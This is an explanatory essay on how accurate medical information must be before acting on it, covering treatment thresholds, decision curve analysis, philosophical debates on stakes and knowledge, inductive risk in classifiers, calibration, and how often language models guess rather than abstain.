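The more good a treatment does, the lower the risk at which it becomes worth giving. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which only offsets the 1% risk of the side effect.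 If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

### When weak evidence is enough

High stakes call for more certainty before acting when a mistaken action would do great harm. If the stakes are high because the disease is deadly, and the treatment is fairly safe, the probability of disease needed to justify treatment is low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that a doctor may be right to give antibiotics for pneumonia at a probability below 10%. It also describes patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, who are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many physicians said they would start blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as little as 5 to 10%. At 5%, 19 of every 20 patients treated would not have a clot.

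The size of the stakes alone therefore does not determine the required accuracy. If a right action gains 1,000 and a wrong one loses 99,000, the required accuracy is 99%. If the right action gains 99,000 and the wrong one loses 1,000, it is 1%. The stakes are 100,000 in both cases, so the accuracy tolerance is the same. A doctor may be justified in acting on weak evidence when nothing better is available, but still be wrong to ignore a slightly better source that is easy to get.

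A system that reports only the most likely diagnosis can hide a risk that ought to prompt action. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency patient with chest discomfort. The AI system gives acid reflux a probability of 52%, muscular pain 18%, and three dangerous conditions a combined 30%. Patients who really have reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, but this patient's risk is about 5.6% when the dangerous conditions are included. A torn aorta accounts for more than a third of that risk, although its probability is only 4%. The doctor should therefore investigate further even though the most likely diagnosis is harmless.

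### When to look for more information

Doctors can often run a test before deciding, and Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to this case in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two further probabilities, a "testing" threshold below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold above which the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two, because outside that range its result could not change what the doctor does.

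According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an exercise test for coronary artery disease is positive in 70% of people who have the disease and in 15% of people who don't. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile when the disease is more likely than not. If a patient has a 30% chance of disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 13%, so the result determines whether to treat. If the patient has typical angina and a 90% chance of disease, even a negative result leaves the chance at 76%, and the doctor should treat either way. Under these assumptions, the test is useful for patients whose initial chance of disease is between about 18% and 74%. The range is narrower if the test is risky or expensive.

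*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who is choosing between two treatments and can consult an AI system at some cost to the patient. Consulting is worth that cost only when the doctor's initial confidence in one treatment is in a middle range, because a doctor who is already nearly sure does not expect the advice to change the decision.

Advice can also move a doctor's estimate out of the range in which testing seems worthwhile. If an AI system raises the estimated chance of coronary disease from 60% to 80%, a doctor who would have ordered the exercise test now treats without it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses cases like this, in which people receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to pay for. The advice can make the final decision worse as well as better, because it affects what else people find out. If doctors use an AI system in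 place of a test they would otherwise have run, its accuracy is therefore only a partial measure of its value.

### Why overall accuracy cannot rank two tests

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to use the treatment threshold to compare diagnostic tests by their net benefit. Net benefit is the number of ill patients a test correctly identifies, minus the number of false alarms multiplied by H/B, the harm of treating a healthy patient relative to the benefit of treating an ill one. This weight is 1/9 at a treatment threshold of 10% and 1 at a threshold of 50%. Vickers and colleagues compare the weight to the exchange rate that an importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars needs to calculate profit.

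Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Test A identifies 90 of them and gives 200 false alarms. Test B identifies 70 and gives 40 false alarms. The table compares the two tests with treating everyone and treating nobody. Net benefit is the number of ill patients that a test with no false alarms would have to identify to be equally useful.

| Strategy | Ill patients identified | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 50% threshold |
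|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90 | 200 | 79% | 67.8 | −110 |
| Test B | 70 | 40 | 93% | 65.6 | 30 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 | −800 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Test B is far more accurate, but at a 10% threshold test A is slightly better, because the 20 extra cases it finds outweigh its 160 extra false alarms. Test B becomes the better test at a threshold of about 11%. At a 50% threshold, using test A is worse than treating nobody. Treating nobody is 90% accurate, which is more accurate than test A, but it helps none of the ill patients.

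Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, as a 50% decision threshold assumes. At any other threshold, it can rank tests wrongly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They classed accuracy as "improper" at most thresholds that matter in medicine, meaning a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct ones. They recommend reporting net benefit or a similar measure of clinical usefulness, along with checks on the model's probabilities.

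Other ways of combining the two kinds of error into one score have a similar problem. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) used data on 4,658 people to build a model that predicts death from heart disease. They chose the cut-off for treatment, about 31%, with a common statistical criterion that gives equal importance to detecting the ill and clearing the healthy. For doctors or patients whose own threshold was much higher or lower, following the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

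A test may also be unpleasant or dangerous, and researchers can subtract that burden from its net benefit. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer for test A is 400, its burden is 1/400, or 2.5 cases per 1,000 patients. That is enough to cancel its advantage over test B at the 10% threshold, if test B has no burden.

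### A minimum accuracy for AI advice to nurses

In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) calculates the lowest accuracy an AI system can have while keeping nurses' error rate under a chosen target. Tajima assumes that a nurse makes an error when the system is wrong and the nurse relies on it, so the error rate is reliance × (1 − accuracy). In the model, reliance rises with the system's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience.

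For novices on complex tasks, the system has to be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. At 89% accuracy, the system is wrong 11% of the time and these novices follow its advice about 94% of the time, so they make errors in roughly 10% of cases. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the minimums are 81% and 54%.

Tajima warns that these figures are illustrative and that the order of the groups means more than the exact numbers. The data on how reliance changes with accuracy come from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers with no clinical role used a computer's predictions to guess whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The effects of experience and difficulty are Tajima's own assumptions, informed by earlier research. The result for novices on complex tasks is still fairly robust, since the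 accuracy needed to keep errors below 10% stayed between 80% and 90% even when Tajima reversed the assumed effect of difficulty. Tajima also predicts error rates of 26 to 41% for novices using current chatbots on complex tasks, but that prediction uses benchmarks published in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

A bigger problem with reading the figures as the accuracy at which AI becomes useful is that, in the main version of the model, a nurse who ignores the system is never wrong, so the system can only do harm. The minimum is low for experienced nurses because they ignore the system often enough to limit the damage, but they would do better without it. Tajima also tried a version in which nurses make mistakes of their own. If experienced nurses in that version are right only 70% of the time by themselves, no level of AI accuracy brings their error rate on simple tasks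 below 10%, because they sometimes override good advice.

Tajima also tested what happens if nurses catch wrong advice. If they catch half of the errors they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy that novices need on complex tasks to keep the error rate below 20% falls from 78% to 52%. Checking makes a large difference here, as it does in the general rule. But Tajima chose the 10% and 20% targets to cover a plausible range, and the model does not include how serious an error is. A 10% error rate might be acceptable when choosing a dressing for a minor wound but would be intolerable for a dose of insulin. A hospital would still have to compare gains with losses to choose its target.

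### The objection that medical outcomes resist numbers

Those gains and losses are hard to quantify. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that in most applications the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure. A year of chronic pain, for example, has no market price, and a patient may reasonably refuse to put a number on the fear of cancer.

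Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that the rule requires only the ratio of loss to profit, so nobody has to put a value on each separately. A doctor who cannot state a ratio can work backwards from the probability of disease. If a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, treatment makes sense only if leaving an ill patient untreated is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Many doctors and patients could say whether it is, even if they could not say exactly how much worse it is.

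A rough range of thresholds is often enough too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries proposed risk thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to three for every two cancers. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the clinicians can all use it without agreeing on a threshold. If the best model changes within the range, as it would with tests A and B, they know which differences in threshold affect the choice of model.

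*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* reports a case in which rough numbers settled a disagreement about surgery. A patient with chronic pancreatitis and his physicians wanted an operation, but the surgeons were reluctant because 5% of patients died from it. About 60% got pain relief. The man could expect to live another 20 years if he survived the operation, and he said that 20 years in pain were worth 12 years without it. The chapter puts the value of surgery at 16.8 pain-free years, compared with 12 without surgery, and the surgeons agreed to operate. The 16.8 figure leaves out deaths from surgery, and the correct figure is about 16. The mistake doesn't affect the decision, because the death rate would have to reach 29% before surgery became the worse choice. The patient's estimate didn't need to be exact either, because surgery would still have been better if he had valued his 20 years in pain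 at 18 pain-free years.

A doctor who decides on a biopsy without using numbers still weighs costs and benefits, because the decision implicitly sets a threshold for risk. Vickers and colleagues note that a model predicting a 40% risk of cancer does not help with this decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* (1984) observes that courts also weigh costs and benefits, though less numerically, when they judge whether a physician acted as a "reasonable and prudent" practitioner.

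Still, doctors have made little use of the threshold model, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, because its results have seemed implausibly far from the thresholds they apply in practice. The paper partly attributes this gap to the original model not explicitly including patients' preferences. It adds a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the disease, so a patient who thinks a major bleed is twice as bad as a clot has twice the threshold for taking a blood thinner as one who thinks they are equally bad. A gap between the model and practice could mean that doctors are mistaken, or that they have noticed a drawback the calculation omits, so a surprising result is a reason to check for omitted drawbacks before acting on it.

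The objection is most persuasive when the available numbers measure the wrong thing. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a diagnostic error by multiplying a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333. This is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, but it leaves out the loss to a patient whose cancer goes undiagnosed and who never sues. Including that loss would make the estimate far higher and reduce the accuracy tolerance in proportion, so the required accuracy depends heavily on whose losses are counted.

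## Whether high stakes change what one knows, and who sets the standard

The consequences of an error affect how sure someone should be before acting. Some philosophers hold that they also affect whether the person knows the answer at all. If they are right, a student and a nurse could read the same correct dose in the same chatbot reply, with the same reasons to believe it, and only the student would know it, because a mistake by the nurse could harm a patient.

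Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, because practical matters encroach on a question that seems to be only about truth and evidence. Its opponents are called purists. Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* defines purism as the view that knowledge depends only on factors relevant to truth, such as how good the evidence is or how reliably the person formed the belief.

### Same evidence, different stakes

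Keith DeRose introduced the best-known pair of cases in 1992, and Jason Stanley reworked it in 2005. Baril quotes Stanley's version in *Pragmatic encroachment and practical reasons*. Hannah and her wife Sarah drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and find long queues. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she expects it to be open tomorrow. In one version they have no bills due, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open. In the other they have a bill to pay and hardly any money in the account. Sarah says that banks change their hours, and Hannah concedes that she doesn't know it will be open. Many people think Hannah is right both times, even though her evidence is the same.

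Fantl and McGrath (2002) give a similar pair of cases in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*. A holidaymaker at a station in Boston idly asks a stranger whether the train makes the small stops, such as Foxboro. The stranger, who was told by the ticket office that it does, says yes. The holidaymaker then seems to know that the train makes those stops. A second traveller, whose career depends on reaching Foxboro in time, overhears the same sort of conversation but seems not to know until he has checked.

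Experiments on whether ordinary people share these reactions have had mixed results. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, found no effect of stakes across cultures. Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, studied 17 populations in 11 countries and found no detectable effect when participants judged whether a character with fixed evidence knew something. Stakes did affect how much evidence participants said the character would have to collect to know it.

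A third method, asking whether people would withdraw a claim to know something, produces larger effects. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov 2025) describes an experiment by Dinges and Zakkou in which participants imagined saying that they knew the bank would be open. When they learned nothing new, 9.8% withdrew the claim, compared with 48% when they learned that a lot depended on it and 96.1% when they received evidence against it. Shurakov replicated the effect and also found it for claims about what somebody else knows. The latter result fits DeRose's explanation better than Stanley's. DeRose holds that the standard for the word "know" shifts with the speaker's situation, while Stanley holds that the stakes of the person who has the belief count. But about half of the participants kept their claim when the stakes were high, and some of the others may only have become more careful about what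 they were willing to say.

### The argument from action

Fantl and McGrath did not think that such reactions could settle the dispute, and offered an argument that doesn't depend on them. Applied to the train, it goes like this:

1. If the second traveller knows that the train stops in Foxboro, he can use that fact as a reason for what he does.
2. If the train stops in Foxboro, his best course is to board at once, since checking would only cost him time. So if he knows that it stops there, it is reasonable for him to board without checking.
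3. With his career at stake, it is not reasonable to board on a stranger's word without checking.
4. Therefore he does not know that the train stops in Foxboro.
5. The holidaymaker has the same evidence and does know. The two differ only in their stakes, so stakes can affect what a person knows.

The first two steps are plausible because denying them sounds incoherent. The traveller would sound odd saying that he knows boarding is best but that he had better do something else. The third step follows from ordinary decision theory, since even a small chance of error matters if the error would be bad enough.

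The last step assumes that people can know things despite a small chance of being wrong. Someone who thinks knowledge requires certainty can reject this assumption, but must then say that the holidaymaker doesn't know either, and that hardly anyone knows a train timetable or a drug dose. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) write that they accept their conclusion reluctantly and would give it up if they knew of a good defence of the certainty requirement.

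They also deny that knowing something always gets harder as the stakes rise. In their original theory, knowledge depends on whether the remaining doubt changes what the person should do. Suppose a passenger clearly remembers booking the five o'clock train, could take the seven o'clock if that was wrong, and would have to wait 35 minutes on the telephone to confirm it. The passenger has good enough evidence to know, because calling isn't worth the trouble. The formula for required accuracy likewise depends on the burden of checking and the benefit of acting, as well as the harm of a mistake.

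If what a person knows depends partly on practical circumstances, some strange consequences follow. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne imagine a passenger who learns that the attendant will charge $500 to say where the train stops. Boarding without asking may then be sensible, so the passenger seems to gain knowledge from hearing the price. Fantl and McGrath reply that the passenger still can't fully rely on the train stopping in Foxboro, for example by feeling relieved that the matter is settled. But they accept that a traveller who loses knowledge when an important interview comes up can regain it when the interviewer cancels.

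### Replies from purists

Purists say that stakes change what a person should do but not what the person knows. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrates this with a host who has put two kinds of sandwich in the fridge and remembers that the nut-free ones are on the right. The host then learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. On the purist view, the host still knows which sandwiches are nut-free, because the evidence hasn't changed, but now has a good reason to check before serving them.

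Baron Reed uses a quiz to make the same point. A participant who knows Roman history well gets a jellybean for each right answer, an extremely painful shock for each wrong one, and nothing for skipping a question. Asked whether Caesar was born in 100 BC, the participant could naturally say "I do know this one" and still skip it. Roeber (2016) is a purist but argues in *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate* that this example is inconclusive, because the participant could just as naturally say "I don't know this one" after a reminder about the shock.

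Roeber's own counterexample involves almost no stakes. Participants in a survey are offered a keychain for picking true statements. In one question, they choose between "Plato wrote the *Republic*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Plato wrote the *Republic*". The second cannot be false, so it is the only reasonable choice. But if knowing that Plato wrote the *Republic* allowed participants to take it for granted, the two answers would be equally good. The link between knowledge and action therefore implies that the participants don't know who wrote the *Republic*, which is very hard to believe. This seems a more serious problem for the argument than the quiz, since nobody can explain it away as caution about a shock.

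McGrath (2016), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, looks for a way to keep the first step of the argument while avoiding the conclusion. Perhaps the second traveller does know that the train stops in Foxboro, and this is a reason to board, but the risk of being wrong defeats that reason. McGrath considers four ways in which this could happen:

- **The risk could outweigh the reason.** But it makes little sense to weigh the fact that the train stops in Foxboro against a serious risk that it doesn't.
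- **It could cancel the reason**, as being released from a promise cancels the reason to keep it. But then something the traveller knows would no longer be a reason for him to act, which contradicts the first step.
- **It could weaken the reason.** But getting to Foxboro on time is as good a reason for boarding as ever.
- **It could forbid him to act on the reason**, as an order may forbid a soldier to act on his own judgement. A soldier can sensibly say that he has a conclusive reason he isn't allowed to act on. It would be absurd for the traveller to say so.

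McGrath concludes that nobody has yet given a plausible account of where the argument fails, which is weaker than saying that it succeeds.

Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, tries to explain why the cases are so persuasive if purism is true. A boss's intelligence makes it fitting to admire him, while the prospect of promotion only makes it useful. Leary imagines an employee, Adima, who works late for people she admires and has plenty of evidence that her boss is admirable. There is a small chance that he is secretly a sexual harasser, in which case staying late would put her in danger. This gives Adima a practical reason not to admire him, but her admiration is still just as fitting on the evidence she has. Leary argues that Hannah's belief about the bank is risky in the same way, which gives her a practical reason not to settle on it even though her evidence is good enough for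 knowledge. Thinking about the danger also draws people's attention to the chance of error, so they may mistake a practical problem for a lack of evidence.

That explains the reactions to the cases well. But a defender of encroachment could answer that belief differs from admiration because people need beliefs to decide what to do, and the five-step argument relies on that connection between belief and action.

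### A correct dose from a chatbot

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a drug to give a child with failing kidneys, and the reply is correct. A student revising for an exam gets the same reply. According to encroachment, the student may know the dose even though the nurse doesn't know it until she has checked. According to purism, either both know it or neither does. On both views, the nurse should look up the dose before giving the drug, and the reply is equally likely to be right for either reader.

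Whether "I know the dose" is a good defence depends on which view is right. If encroachment is true, a nurse who knows the dose has done enough, so "Do I know this?" is a good question to ask before an injection. If purism is true, she could know the dose and still be reckless to act on it. A hospital can avoid the dispute by asking staff whether they have checked the dose instead of whether they know it. If a nurse skips the check, a correct answer and the child's recovery don't excuse her, because she took the same risk as a nurse who got a wrong answer.

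The philosophers disagree about whether stakes that a person is unaware of can affect what she knows. In another of Stanley's cases, Hannah remembers and reasons as before, but neither she nor Sarah is aware of the bill. Stanley thinks that Hannah doesn't know the bank will be open. According to Gao, Fantl and McGrath deny that stakes she is unaware of can affect her knowledge. Many patients who use chatbots are in Hannah's position. A man who asks about a painkiller for his headache may be unaware that his kidneys are failing, and so have no reason to double-check the answer. Telling him to be more careful when the stakes are high will not protect him, but the chatbot might if its developers have trained it to ask about his kidneys.

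### Inductive risk

The people who produce information also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this makes value judgments part of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In Rudner's example, the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because people could die if the first is false. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

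Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey. No single verdict of "safe" suits both, but each can combine the same probability with the consequences of an error in their own case.

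Later philosophers answered that values affect the probabilities too. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also take inductive risks when they choose methods, accept data and interpret results. Daniel Steel made a similar point about the background knowledge and models behind any probability. Suppose researchers are estimating how often a certain shadow on a scan means cancer, and some of the biopsies are borderline. If they count those as cancer, the estimate goes up. A doctor who later reads that the risk is 12% cannot see or reverse that choice.

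Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. Eric Winsberg made this kind of argument about climate models, but Karaca mentions Wendy Parker's objection that he exaggerated how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty.

Jeffrey's proposal is still useful even if his critics are right. Relabelling a few biopsies might move an estimate from 12% to 14%, which would rarely change what a doctor does. The cut-off for treatment matters more, because moving it from 10% to 20% would reverse the advice for every patient whose estimate falls between the two. Reporting the probability leaves the choice of cut-off to the people who will bear the consequences.

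### Error costs inside a classifier

Many medical AI systems do not follow Jeffrey's advice. A binary classifier sorts cases into two groups, such as cancer and no cancer. During training, software compares the model's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty for errors. Karaca argues that the data alone do not determine which model is best, so developers must decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error, which requires a judgment about social values.

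Developers who penalise every error equally are still judging how serious each error is. Equal penalties, like comparisons by overall accuracy, count a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so training may favour a model that raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers.

Many classifiers calculate a score and then apply a cut-off to it. Doctors who see only the resulting label cannot tell a patient barely over the cut-off from one far above it. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a patient that their chest pain can wait until Monday, it implies that the risk is low enough to accept, but the patient sees neither the risk nor the standard for "low enough".

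### Whose values set the cut-off

In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), Jonathan Birch and colleagues object to fixed cut-offs in diagnostic AI. Patients differ in how they weigh a missed diagnosis against a false one, so a cut-off that suits one patient may be wrong for another. They propose that clinicians find out beforehand how each patient weighs these errors and take that into account when using the system.

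For example, an AI system might estimate that two patients each have a 10% chance of cancer. The first watched a parent die of a cancer that doctors found too late, and would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies for every cancer found, which means having a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 5%. The second once bled badly after a biopsy and would accept only four, which raises the threshold to 20%. If the system uses a fixed threshold of 8%, it recommends a biopsy to both. That is right for the first patient and wrong for the second, although both risk estimates are correct.

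Giving people the numbers alone can also cause problems. In *Medical AI, inductive risk and the communication of uncertainty*, Birch discusses patients with brain injuries who do not respond outwardly to spoken commands but whose brain activity suggests they understand them. Machine learning can be used to look for this activity in scalp electrode recordings, but these methods have a high false discovery rate, meaning a large share of their positive results are wrong. Birch argues that telling families this rate may confuse, alarm and mislead them.

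One reason is that the rate describes a whole group of patients. Suppose that 15 of 100 patients can understand commands, and that a test detects 12 of them but also gives a positive result for 17 of the other 85. Then 59% of positive results are wrong. But if a patient has already shown ambiguous signs of awareness, and doctors put the chance of understanding at 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 80%. A family that heard only the 59% figure would probably think the patient was more likely not to understand. Birch suggests grading the strength of the evidence, combining it with a starting probability suited to the patient, and expressing the result in standard phrases for different levels of probability. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore needs somebody who can turn a general error rate into a probability for one patient.

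Adjusting cut-offs to patients' values has practical difficulties. Conversations about values take time and are impossible with unconscious patients. People's answers may depend on whether the doctor describes an operation as 95% safe or 5% fatal. A patient may also ask for a high threshold because they overestimate the danger of a biopsy, and they then need better information before anyone changes the setting. Each cut-off produces different numbers of missed cases and false alarms, so a developer who has tested a system at one setting has not shown how well it works at the others, which matters to regulators as well as doctors. If many people choose a low threshold, everyone waits longer for a biopsy, so a public screening programme has reason to set a common standard.

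These difficulties are smaller if doctors ask only the patients whose answers could change the recommendation. Clinicians proposed thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. If patients' own thresholds cover a similar range, a woman with a 2% or a 70% risk would get the same recommendation whatever her threshold. Only women whose risk is between 5% and 40% would need the longer conversation, provided that the system reports a reliable probability rather than just a label. For patients who cannot or do not want to choose, a hospital could use a default threshold and publish the balance between false positives and false negatives behind it, so that doctors and patients can object.

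## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Once a hospital has decided how accurate a source must be for a task, it has to find out whether a particular source is good enough. In addition to the source's average test score, the hospital needs to know how severe the errors are, which patients they affect, whether a reader would notice them, and whether the source indicates uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.

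### Which errors, and for which patients

Suppose two chatbots each answer 97% of a hospital's test questions correctly, but one makes all its mistakes about the history of medicine and the other about doses. If a historical mistake does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 1,000, acting on a thousand answers would do 30 units of harm with the first chatbot and 30,000 with the second. A useful test therefore grades errors by severity, as Wu and colleagues did with their ratings from 1 to 9.

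An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the source does badly. If 90% of the test questions are about adults and 10% are about children, a chatbot that is right 99% of the time about adults and 79% of the time about children scores 97% overall. Staff on a children's ward who relied on the overall figure would expect three errors in 100 answers and get 21.

Language models probably do worst on facts that few people have written about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after only the first stage of training. Later training can reduce these errors, for instance by teaching the model to say it doesn't know. Doses are less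 arbitrary than birthdays, but models can have the same problem with doses for unusual patients.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen an ordinary date and had no reason to doubt it. The researchers also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, which anyone can see is wrong by looking at the word. Asking a question several times exposes errors like the birthdays, because the answers disagree, but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as one it learned from an outdated guideline.

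### Calibration

A reader who cannot spot a source's errors could still use it safely if those errors were reliably flagged. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers: 500 at 99% confidence, 300 at 90% and 200 at 60%. If it is well calibrated, 495, 270 and 120 of these are right, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%. A nurse whose task requires 95% accuracy would reject the system if she knew only the overall figure. If she knows the confidence of each answer, she can act on the 500 at 99% and look up the rest. But if the system is overconfident and only 460 of those 500 are right, she will unknowingly act on answers that are 92% accurate.

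Good calibration isn't enough, though. A system that attaches a confidence of 88.5% to every answer, and is right 88.5% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives the nurse no way to tell which answers she can use. To be useful, a system must also report higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A system can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about children and underconfident about adults, so a hospital needs to check calibration for each important group of patients.

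### Telling a system how sure it has to be

Instead of stating its confidence, a system can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not confident enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models do this too rarely because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns, on average, 0.1 points more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting a model search for sources reduces its errors, but under this scoring it still scores best by guessing when the search finds nothing.

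They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t, and the penalty that goes with it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. So the system gains by answering only when its chance of being right, p, is above the target, t. The table shows the results for a system that is 80% sure of an answer.

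| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1 | Abstain |
| 99% | 99 | −19 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

This is the rule for required accuracy, with a gain of 1 from a right answer and a loss of t/(1 − t) from a wrong one, so the required accuracy for a task can be used as the confidence target. A student revising for an exam might want a target of 50%, and a nurse about to give an injection might want 99%. A system that is 80% sure of the dose should answer the student but refer the nurse to a reference book. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the target is left unstated, no model that is sometimes wrong will be best for everyone, because some users want more answers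 and others want fewer errors.

The proposal works only if the system can estimate its own chance of being right and act on that estimate. Testers can check this by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing how often the system answers and how often it is wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, a model much smaller than today's leading ones. With no target, the model was more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would suit a user who loses less from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, which is hardly ever true in medicine. The model abstained more when the instructions set a higher target, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point on the target, so the model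 did not follow targets accurately enough for a nurse to take "99%" literally.

Long answers need more care than single facts because each added statement could be wrong. Kalai and colleagues count an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a system with a 95% target should leave out the statements it is least sure of, or decline to answer. In medicine, leaving out a statement may also cause harm.

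The scoring rule also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty. Half the right dose loses as many points as ten times the right dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm would be better, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. A confidence target also doesn't help users who don't know what is at stake, because they have no reason to ask for 99%.

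### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version.

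Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses an unusual denominator for the test's "hallucination rate". The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. It therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to give the right one.

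Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also varies with the effort setting, as Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

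The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not mean that it gets 59% of all questions wrong. According to its published scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, even though it has the highest accuracy of any model on the test.

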